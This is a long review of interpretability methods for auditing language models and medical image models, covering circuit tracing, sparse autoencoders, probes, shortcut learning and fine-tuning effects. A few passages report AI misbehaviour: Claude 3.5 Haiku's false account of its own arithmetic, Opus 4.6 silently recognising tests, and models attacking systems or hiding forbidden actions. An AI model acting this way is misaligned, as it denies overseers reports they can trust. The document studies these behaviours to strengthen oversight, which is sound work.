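*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested explanations by changing neurons' activations. Suppose a neuron is said to represent years. The researchers give the model a prompt such as "The year after 1999 is" and replace the neuron's activation with the one it had for a different year. If the neuron does represent the year, the answer should change to match. They applied this test to Bills and colleagues' explanations of GPT-2 neurons and found that even the highest-scoring explanations had high error rates, and that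 the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

Autoencoder features have passed some tests of this kind. When Templeton and colleagues held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output at that strength, but not how much it contributes at normal strength, which an auditor would want to know about an ordinary answer.

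#### Tracing circuits

A circuit is a group of connected parts of a model that together perform a task. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the circuit that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, uses to choose a letter in multiple-choice questions. Most such work at the time used far smaller models.

The standard methods worked at this size. Copying activations between runs showed which parts of the model affected the answer, and a small set mattered most. Some of these seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "third option". But when random letters replaced the usual A, B, C and D, this account explained only part of what those parts did. The relevant parts of a large model were easier to find than to describe correctly.

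By 2025, Anthropic could trace circuits through features instead of whole components. The company's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in several steps:

1. The researchers trained sparse features to stand in for part of the computation in each layer.
2. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the features after it.
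3. They removed the weak connections and grouped related features by hand, which left a diagram of possible steps.
4. They suppressed or boosted features in the original model to check that the output changed as the diagram predicted.

In one case, the prompt described a pregnant woman with pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The diagram contained active features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a symptom that fitted another condition, so the features had influenced its answer in a way that an auditor could not have learned from the answer alone.

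The method also showed that Haiku gave a false explanation of its own arithmetic. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one path estimated the total while another computed its last digit. But when the model was asked how it had reached the answer, its response described carrying the one, as taught in school.

These examples come from the roughly one quarter of attempted prompts for which the researchers obtained a satisfying account. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours. The stand-in features also left some of the computation unexplained, so a real cause might not appear in the diagram. Circuit tracing can therefore give much better evidence that a factor influenced an answer than that no other factor did.

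### Whether features help an auditor

The main alternative to features is a simpler tool, the probe, which is the kind of classifier that Boppana and colleagues used to predict a model's answer partway through its reasoning. An auditor looking for harmful requests could record the model's activity on examples of harmful and harmless requests, then train a probe to separate them. An autoencoder needs no labelled examples, but its features may not match what the auditor is looking for.

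In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well ordinary probes and probes restricted to about 20 autoencoder features detected harmful intent. The ordinary probes did so almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt absent from their training data. The restricted probes did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce or wrongly labelled data. Autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

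Changing a model's behaviour through its features is also difficult. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

The comparison with probes favours the probe in one respect, because the researchers already knew what to look for. The auditor of the X-ray model would train a probe for the marker only after suspecting it, while a list of features might reveal the marker even if the auditor had not suspected it. The list has this advantage only if it includes a feature for the marker.

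#### A shift in priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly to fully understand how models work, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

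Capability growth has increased the need to read models' internal activity, partly because their written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and Lindsey also cites OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. Investigators also increasingly need to know what a model was computing when it attacked a real computer system or tried to hide a forbidden action. Researchers still can't read internal activity completely, but they can answer a narrow question like that without a map of the whole model.

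*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that translates a model's activations into sentences. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. One learned to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learned to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewarded the pair when the rebuilt activation was close to the original, so the description had to carry information about it.

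The researchers used the method on three Claude models up to Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's most capable. It revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 had recognized that it was being tested but had not written this in its output, and the researchers confirmed these cases by other methods. It also revealed traits of the user that the model had inferred, such as gender or occupation. An auditor checking for a cue like the patient's sex could use such a finding as a lead.

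The descriptions are much easier to read than a list of features, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not directly train for truth or clarity. A description could help rebuild an activation and still include a false detail, so it needs checking just as a model's own explanation does. The copies that write and read the descriptions also grow with the model under study. This may help the method work on larger models, but it makes the auditor rely on copies that are hard to inspect.

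### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to train models to be easier to interpret. In OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero. In the sparsest, only about one in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron connected to few others, so the researchers could trace by hand how the network performed a task.

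In one task, the model had to end a piece of Python text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The researchers isolated a few components that detected the opening mark, recorded whether it was single or double, and copied that information to the end. Across their tasks, circuits like this one were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about as well.

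Making a model sparser at a fixed size made it easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing the size of sparse models improved the trade-off between the two. But the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of equal ability, so nobody could currently build a leading model this way.

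#### Steerling-8B and its concept layer

Guide Labs, a company that sells models designed to be interpretable, has taken a cheaper route. Its 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B has an ordinary kind of transformer at its core, followed by a concept layer through which the result passes on its way to the output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. They then trained the layer to express the transformer's activity as

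h̄ = k̂ + û + ε,

where k̂ comes from the labelled concepts, û from additional concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The model's score for a possible next token y is a weighted sum of h̄, so it splits exactly into

score(y) = W_y · k̂ + W_y · û + W_y · ε.

Suppose the three parts add 3, 2 and 1 to the score for "pneumonia". The auditor can then list which labelled concepts make up the 3. In an ordinary model, a sparse autoencoder could only estimate this breakdown afterwards.

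Madsen and colleagues trained two types of model, with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. All four measures of interpretability they tracked improved with compute in both types. They used the smaller models to predict the results for Steerling-8B in two ways, using either total compute or the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately.

| Measure | Better result | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
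|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled parts | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the prediction that comes from concepts | Higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between a concept's label and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that more parameters mainly improved the detection of concepts and reduced the overlap, while more training text mainly improved the match between labels and words. The post describes the overlap result as better than predicted, which is true only of the prediction based on compute. The prediction based on parameters and tokens fitted the smaller models better, but it was much too optimistic about overlap.

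The concept layer reduced ability only slightly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The results are strong evidence against the idea that interpretability must get worse with scale, at least for the properties a developer trains for.

The measures capture only part of interpretability. The share of the prediction that comes from concepts includes unlabelled concepts, which outnumber labelled ones three to one, so a model could reach 100% using concepts that nobody had named. In the pneumonia example, the share is (3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1), or 83%, although the named concepts supplied only half of the score.

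Comparing models of different sizes is also complicated because every model had to use the same library of concepts, however small its transformer. The concept layer made up about 89% of the model at 10 million parameters, compared with 4% at 8 billion. Madsen and colleagues think this put the smallest models at a disadvantage in predicting text. It may also have lowered their interpretability scores and made the improvement with size look steeper.

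Further training did not always help. In the final third of Steerling-8B's main training run, the overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts rose sharply. The researchers blamed the training schedule and used a different one in a shorter second stage.

They also used a checkpoint from late in the main run to test whether the concepts controlled the output. They boosted 72 concepts one at a time and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2. Boosting a concept made it more prominent than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but the quality of the writing fell from 1.59 to 0.97. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the boost. The model's training had not included such boosts, so the second stage added them.

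All four measures concern Guide Labs' own concept layer, and its 8-billion-parameter model is far smaller than leading models, some of which have trillions of parameters. The transformer beneath the layer also remains as hard to interpret as any other. If the X-ray model had a concept layer, an auditor could see exactly how much the concept "infected lung" raised the probability of the word "pneumonia", but would still need another method to find out whether the hospital's marker had activated that concept.

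## How domain fine-tuning changes the evidence a model uses

Domain fine-tuning usually raises a model's scores in its field, but the improvement can come from better use of the evidence or from cues peculiar to the new training data. For example, whether an X-ray model relies on a hospital's marker in the image depends largely on the images its developers use to fine-tune it. Researchers have to compare versions of the same base model to isolate the effect of fine-tuning, and many comparisons of medical models with general ones do not do this.

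### Why narrow data encourage shortcuts

A model can learn to tell a disease from the things that usually accompany it only if its training data include cases where one appears without the other. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Its technicians used a portable scanner for 490 of the pneumonia patients, who were too ill to walk, but for only 10 of the others. The rule "portable scanner means pneumonia" is right for 980 images, or 98%, and wrong for only 20. If examining the lungs gives the right answer only 90% of the time, training favours the scanner rule. A collection from many hospitals that use their scanners differently would include far more exceptions to the rule.

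The training method also affects which evidence a model uses. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. If each answer is only a label, such as "pneumonia", the model can rely on any cue that predicts the label. In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict every token of the field's own texts, such as textbooks and reports. A shortcut to the diagnosis helps less here because the model must also predict the description and the argument. Reinforcement learning on a field's questions may lead a model to use the evidence better, but a shortcut that gives the right answer earns the same reward. Reinforcement learning did not make Khan and Bhuyan's search agents cite their sources more faithfully.

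### Pneumonia models that recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues took networks pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned them on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the networks on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for a network that guesses.

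A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH, scored 0.931 on their combined test set, largely by telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only about 1% of NIH's, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. Within each hospital, the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH), about the same as networks trained on just that hospital's X-rays (0.802 and 0.750).

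Zech and colleagues then built five training sets with the same number of patients and the same overall rate of pneumonia, changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. Every network started from the same pretrained model.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai, NIH) | AUC on new patients from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9%, 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
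| 9.9%, 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1%, 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1%, 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly in the training data, the networks did better on the hospitals they were trained on and tended to do worse on Indiana's data. The size of that drop is uncertain because Indiana's data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. But little else differed between the training sets, so this is strong evidence that the mix of fine-tuning data determines whether a network uses the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

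The results also suggest that covering the marker with a grey square could fail as a test, because other parts of the image can reveal the hospital. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied heavily on the metal markers that technicians place in the corner, but in a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. If a diagnostic model used the same signals, covering the marker might not change its output, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignored the hospital.

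A model trained at a single hospital can still use where an image was taken as evidence of disease. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatients from emergency patients without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they later looked through the images.

Early COVID-19 research had an even starker version of this flaw. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* points out that most published models took their images of patients without COVID-19 from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a model could separate the groups by chest size, so the reported accuracy may have been too high. Medical image classifiers can also exploit features correlated with race, according to Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer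 and colleagues (2026) in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*.

### Answering medical questions without the image

Newer medical systems are often vision-language models, which take an image and a written question, so they can learn shortcuts from the question's wording. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) warns that a model trained on chest X-ray questions can learn that certain phrasings nearly always have the answer "yes", without finding the relevant part of the image.

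The simplest way to check whether a model relies on an image is to remove it. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six general models this way on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions and from 87% to 83% on the *JAMA* questions. These results do not prove that the model used shortcuts, because many of the questions describe the patient's symptoms, and a doctor could also answer from those alone.

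The researchers therefore selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. GPT-5 scored 66% with the image and 38% without it. Random guessing among the five options would give 20%. The researchers then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. With the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 91%. Without the image, it fell to 20%, which suggests that the model had been using associations between the question and its original options. GPT-4o scored only 3% without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing lowers the test score but is more useful than guessing, since it tells the user that the image is missing.

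*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading general models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. The models often described the missing images in detail. The researchers also fine-tuned a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

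This experiment shows that training on these questions can reward a model just as well for learning patterns in the text as for using the images, and that we cannot tell from the final score which it learned. Reading the model's explanations might not help either, because the text-only model wrote accounts of the images that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own reference explanations. The experiment does not show that vision-language models fine-tuned on the same questions ignore the images.

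### Whether specialised models use the image more

Removing an image may not show how a model behaves when it has one. Lotfinia and colleagues instead replaced each X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. They did this once with an X-ray that had the same correct answer as the original and once with an X-ray that had the opposite answer. A model that reads X-rays well should keep its correct answers in the first case and change them in the second.

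| | Type | Accuracy | Correct answers changed, same-answer swap | Correct answers changed, opposite-answer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | General | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | General | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Medical | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, regardless of the image. MedGemma, the smallest model, responded to the swaps almost exactly as the much larger Gemma did. The 119B Mistral model changed its answers about equally often in both cases. Neither medical training nor size predicted whether a model used the image. But the models also differ in design and original training, so the comparison cannot show what medical fine-tuning did to any of them.

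Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a medical language model that received only the questions. On questions about findings that were all present, it scored 91.8%, higher than any system that used the image, because it answered "yes" to most questions and "yes" was always correct. On questions that needed the image, every system that used it did better than the text-only model. But these systems still kept about half of their correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer, and they were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the region a radiologist had marked.

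A better comparison would measure how much the same model relies on the image before and after fine-tuning. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) reports only the first measurement. Removing the images lowered the accuracy of two general models, Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B, by 16 and 17 percentage points. The test excluded the fine-tuned versions of these models because training on answers alone can strengthen a model's preference for certain answer positions, which can make the result hard to interpret. An auditor would want to measure that preference too, because it is itself a shortcut that fine-tuning can introduce.

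### Training on answers alone

In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) held the base model fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on medical images with questions and answers, then asked it to draw a box around a named organ in 418 test cases. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect box scores 1, and always drawing a box in the centre of the image scored 0.10.

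The researchers compared fine-tuning on answers alone with two alternatives that added examples of boxes. One alternative used correct boxes, and the other shuffled them so that the model could learn the format but not the correct locations.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy on short-answer questions | Overlap with the correct box |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.6% | 0.11 |
| Answers only | 77.1% | No usable boxes |
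| Answers and shuffled boxes | 79.7% | 0.02 |
| Answers and correct boxes | 78.4% | 0.39 |

After training on answers alone, the model responded to requests for a box with text such as "Left Lung". It had become more accurate on these questions, but an auditor could no longer get it to point to anything. The original model's boxes were hardly better than a fixed box in the centre, so the loss was limited. Including correct boxes in the last training mix greatly improved the model's ability to locate organs without reducing its accuracy, though they made up only about 15% of the mix. On images it had never seen in training, the overlap between its boxes and the correct ones was still 0.36, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.5, the best of the general models on the full test.

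*MedGround* (2026) found that fine-tuning on verified image regions made both general and medical models better at locating what a question refers to. But medical training does not automatically teach a model to show which part of an image it is using. Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-4B, the two medical models that Chen and colleagues tested without fine-tuning on verified regions, scored only 0.07 and 0.05.

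A correct box also does not prove that the answer depended on that region. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 only the correct region, its accuracy on short-answer questions about anatomy fell from 85% to 67%. The researchers think the model needed the surrounding anatomy, although the unusual cropped images may have caused some of the drop. A box may show an auditor where to look, but the auditor would still have to cover or replace that part of the image to test whether it affected the answer.

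### How fine-tuning affects reliance on supplied text

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that fine-tuning on examples that include a document increases a model's reliance on documents only at first. They fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters on general instructions, regularly testing them on text that contradicted what they had memorised. The proportion of answers that followed the text rose and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving.

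On passages about invented world events, Llama 2 7B followed the text about 40% of the time before fine-tuning and almost 90% of the time early in fine-tuning, then the rate gradually declined. Its average across the tests rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. An auditor who compared only the first and last versions would see little change, and a developer who chose the version with the best benchmark scores would miss the one that relied most on its documents.

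Goyal and colleagues trace the decline to examples in which the document repeats something the model already knows. Under the usual training method, an example's pull on the model's score for the right answer is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect:

| | Early: probability of right answer | Early: pull | Later: probability of right answer | Later: pull |
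|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is only in the document | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Answer is also in memory | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Early in training, examples that require the document influence the model most, so it learns to read the document. Once it can do that, those examples change it little. Examples that it can also answer from memory then have the most influence, and the model can improve on them by relying more on memory. The researchers proved that this happens in a simplified one-layer model.

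Experiments on full-sized models support the explanation. Keeping only the training examples that included a document did not prevent the decline in reliance on the document. Removing the quarter of examples that the model could predict most easily without the document almost prevented it. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes paired with textbook answers could therefore weaken the model's reliance on the notes, even though every example includes a note.

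Adding documents with altered facts to the training data had worked well for Longpre and colleagues, but it had mixed results with Llama 2 7B. The model improved on altered biographies, which resembled the added examples, but not on instructions to end a famous saying differently. Its score on an ordinary reading test also fell from 76% to 62%.

#### Newer comparisons of base and tuned models

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with the versions their developers had tuned to follow instructions. When the prompt contained a single false sentence, such as one stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball, the base models followed it 65 to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22 to 37%. When the same claim came in a coherent passage with supporting details, the base models followed it at least 98% of the time and the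 tuned models 88 to 99%.

Tuning may therefore make models less likely to accept bare assertions, but not much less likely to follow a convincing document. That is reassuring for systems that answer from retrieved passages, unless the passage is false. Tuned models may still resist a convincing document if it makes claims they were trained to avoid, such as the harmful ones in Zahraei and colleagues' documents.

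*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found a similar pattern when users expressed a mistaken belief. Base models were generally at least as likely as tuned ones to agree with the user, but the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed 18% more than its base version. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models were less likely to follow the text. These comparisons keep the base model fixed, but developers usually combine several tuning methods, so the comparisons cannot show which method caused the change.

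Prompt format may also matter. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuned models became worse at using supplied text when the prompt was in a chat format. The 2024 version of the paper reported that few examples in three instruction datasets depended on the supplied text. Marking those examples during fine-tuning, and adding the same mark to later prompts, helped models use the text.

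### Whether answers still depend on the reasoning

In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) tested causal faithfulness before and after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical, common-sense and mathematical data. Like Lanham and colleagues, they cut each model's reasoning short and checked whether the answer stayed the same.

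Fine-tuning on medical exam questions or common-sense questions generally made Llama's answers depend less on its reasoning. A test that replaced the later reasoning steps with meaningless filler gave similar results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed little. Lobo and colleagues suggest this is because larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task. But GPT-4's answers already depended little on its reasoning before fine-tuning, so there was less room for a decline. The researchers also trained a compressed copy of Llama themselves but fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's service, so size was not the only difference.

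One example shows how fine-tuning can make a model's reasoning less useful to an auditor. The question described a man with a painful eye and referred to a photograph, which Llama could not see. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote six varied steps, including an invented description of the photograph, and named one disease in its reasoning but a different one in its answer. An auditor could see where this reasoning went wrong. After fine-tuning, the model kept repeating almost the same sentence, that the eye problem was serious and needed immediate attention, which left an auditor almost nothing to check.

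The medical and common-sense examples included only answers, while the mathematics examples also included worked solutions. Llama's reasoning stayed more faithful after training on the mathematics examples than after training on the others. This suggests that showing a model how to reach the answer helps keep its reasoning relevant, although differences between the subjects could also explain the result. Bentham and colleagues' objection applies here too, since fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer correctly without reasoning.

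Training directly for faithful reasoning has had mixed success. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning models on examples selected for faithfulness. On two reasoning datasets, some selection methods helped GPT-3.5 but left Llama 3 8B below the baseline. On a third dataset, training made reasoning more faithful but reduced accuracy by about 20%.

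Teaching a model to stick to a supplied text can also make it worse at following instructions. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning the 7B model Vicuna on tasks that required a supplied text made it more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following score by 38%. Its answers also became shorter, but the score still dropped considerably among answers of similar length.

### Repairing a model that has learned a shortcut

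A model that relies on a shortcut may also have learned the real evidence. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a repair based on this idea, which leaves most of the network unchanged. Suppose the last layer of the X-ray model calculates

score = 1 × (cloudy lung) + 3 × (hospital marker),

where each item is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A healthy patient with the marker scores 3, while a patient with a cloudy lung and no marker scores only 1. The model has detected the cloudy lung but gives it too little weight. If its developers retrain the last layer on a small set of images in which the marker is equally common among healthy and sick patients, the marker no longer predicts anything. The calculation might become

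score = 4 × (cloudy lung) + 0 × (hospital marker).

This method could let developers fix shortcuts without collecting a new training set or retraining the whole model. But when Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, they found that it could improve accuracy for the worst-affected group while leaving the model susceptible to shortcuts. The method also requires someone to know which cue to balance. At Mount Sinai, someone would have had to notice the difference between the scanners before retraining the model.

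## How domain fine-tuning changes what can be read inside a model

Model diffing compares the internal activity or circuits of two models, and researchers mostly use it on a model before and after fine-tuning. An auditor who has both a specialised model and the general model it came from can use it to look for what fine-tuning changed, without first guessing which cue to test.

### Subtracting one model from another

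In the simplest version, the auditor runs the same input through both models, records their activity at the same layer and token, and subtracts one from the other:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(base).

In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, the hospital marker had the direction (1, 0). Suppose an X-ray with the marker produces the activity (0.3, 0.4) in the general model and (1.3, 0.4) in the fine-tuned one. The difference is (1, 0), so fine-tuning has strengthened the response to the marker.

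In a real model, δ contains thousands of numbers, and nobody knows in advance what its direction means. To interpret it, researchers can translate it into words, add it to the model's activations to see how the output changes, or train a sparse autoencoder on many such differences.

It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning created a feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes one solution. Researchers train an autoencoder on the base model, then continue training it, introducing the fine-tuning text and the fine-tuned model in separate stages. If a feature changes when only the model has changed, fine-tuning is the likely cause. Another method trains a single autoencoder on both models at once, but early versions sometimes labelled a concept as new when both models had it.

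### Whether fine-tuning builds new mechanisms

Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning mainly adjusts what a model already has. Early work by Jain, Prakash and others, cited in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), found that it mostly modifies existing abilities and strengthens existing circuits.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested this idea on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and their chat versions. They trained autoencoders on the base models, with 100 active features per token, and then applied them to the chat models. They looked at tokens on which the two versions' activity clearly differed, and measured how far the active features overlapped:

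overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version).

If the base and chat versions of a model each have 100 active features and share 50 of them, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The measured overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so the two versions often had different active features on the same token. The base model's features could still describe much of the chat model's activity. The autoencoder's error in rebuilding that activity was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the difference between the two versions. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift.

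Feature drift means that an auditor can't reuse labels written for the base model without rechecking what activates each feature. A feature that responded to warnings about medicines in the base model may respond to something broader in the hospital's version. The study covered chat training, and training on a specialised field could change features more.

A large internal change may also have little effect on what a model writes. In *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, Blackwell fine-tuned a 70B Llama model separately on four datasets. Advertising copy changed its internal features the most and its outputs the least, while instruction-following examples did the opposite. Blackwell reports a correlation of −0.80 between the two kinds of change and argues that audits should measure both. But with four data points, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance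 a third of the time.

### Whether tools made for the base model still work

Training an autoencoder is expensive, so auditing specialised models would be much cheaper if the general model's autoencoder still worked after fine-tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* that it did for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, except on the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activity. They repaired the Mistral autoencoder by training it on 5 million more tokens, compared with 800 million for a new one. The first 2B Gemma model was an exception, probably because chat training had changed its parameters more than usual.

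Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of the new text and the new model separately. When they switched from web text to conversations, the share of activity that the autoencoders left unexplained rose by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. An autoencoder can therefore fail on a specialised model partly because it wasn't trained on that kind of text.

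There is less evidence on models fine-tuned for a particular field. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, a student project, tested a Gemma model fine-tuned for coding and a Mistral model fine-tuned for mathematics. The autoencoders worked better on the model whose activations had stayed closer to those of its base model.

*PSF-Med* (2026) took an autoencoder made for Google's general Gemma models and applied it to MedGemma 4B, a medical model. It reports that the autoencoder left only 0.54% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a few tokens with very large activity can dominate such a figure, and the paper describes MedGemma as a version of Gemma 2, although Google built it from Gemma 3.

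#### Tools that translate activity into sentences

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, which describes a model's activity in sentences. They took versions made for four general models and applied each to 20 lightly fine-tuned copies of its model. Each copy had learned to play a guessing game in which it hides a secret word and gives hints.

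Researchers measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal activity, on a scale where 1 is the typical spread between ordinary prompts. They also measured how much fine-tuning changed the share of the activity's variance that remained after it was translated into words and back.

| | Movement, ordinary prompts | Movement, prompts about the game | Change in variance explained, ordinary prompts | Change in variance explained, prompts about the game |
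|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Fine-tuning moved the models' internal activity about three to five times as far on prompts about the game as on ordinary ones. For the largest model, the tool also lost the most accuracy on the game prompts, where an auditor would most want to use it. Size may not be the cause, since the four models come from three families. The tool was also more accurate on larger models before fine-tuning, so even after the loss it described the fine-tuned Llama copies about as well as it did the original Qwen model.

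Heavy specialisation was much more damaging. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, and the tool made for the general Qwen model was unusable on it. A hospital that lightly fine-tunes an open model could probably reuse existing tools, but a company that continues pretraining on a very large set of medical data may have to build new ones.

### Autoencoders trained on medical text

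An auditor who has to build a new autoencoder could train it only on text from the field. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, of the company Parsed, tried this in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the activity of Google's general Gemma 2 models, at 2 and 9 billion parameters, as the models read about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these autoencoders with general-purpose ones that had the same number of features.

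The medical autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance at every level of sparsity tested. A general autoencoder has to use most of its features for common patterns in all kinds of text, while a medical one can use them for narrower concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis. The medical autoencoders also left less error that a simple linear formula could predict from the model's activity. Predictable error suggests that an autoencoder has missed some features.

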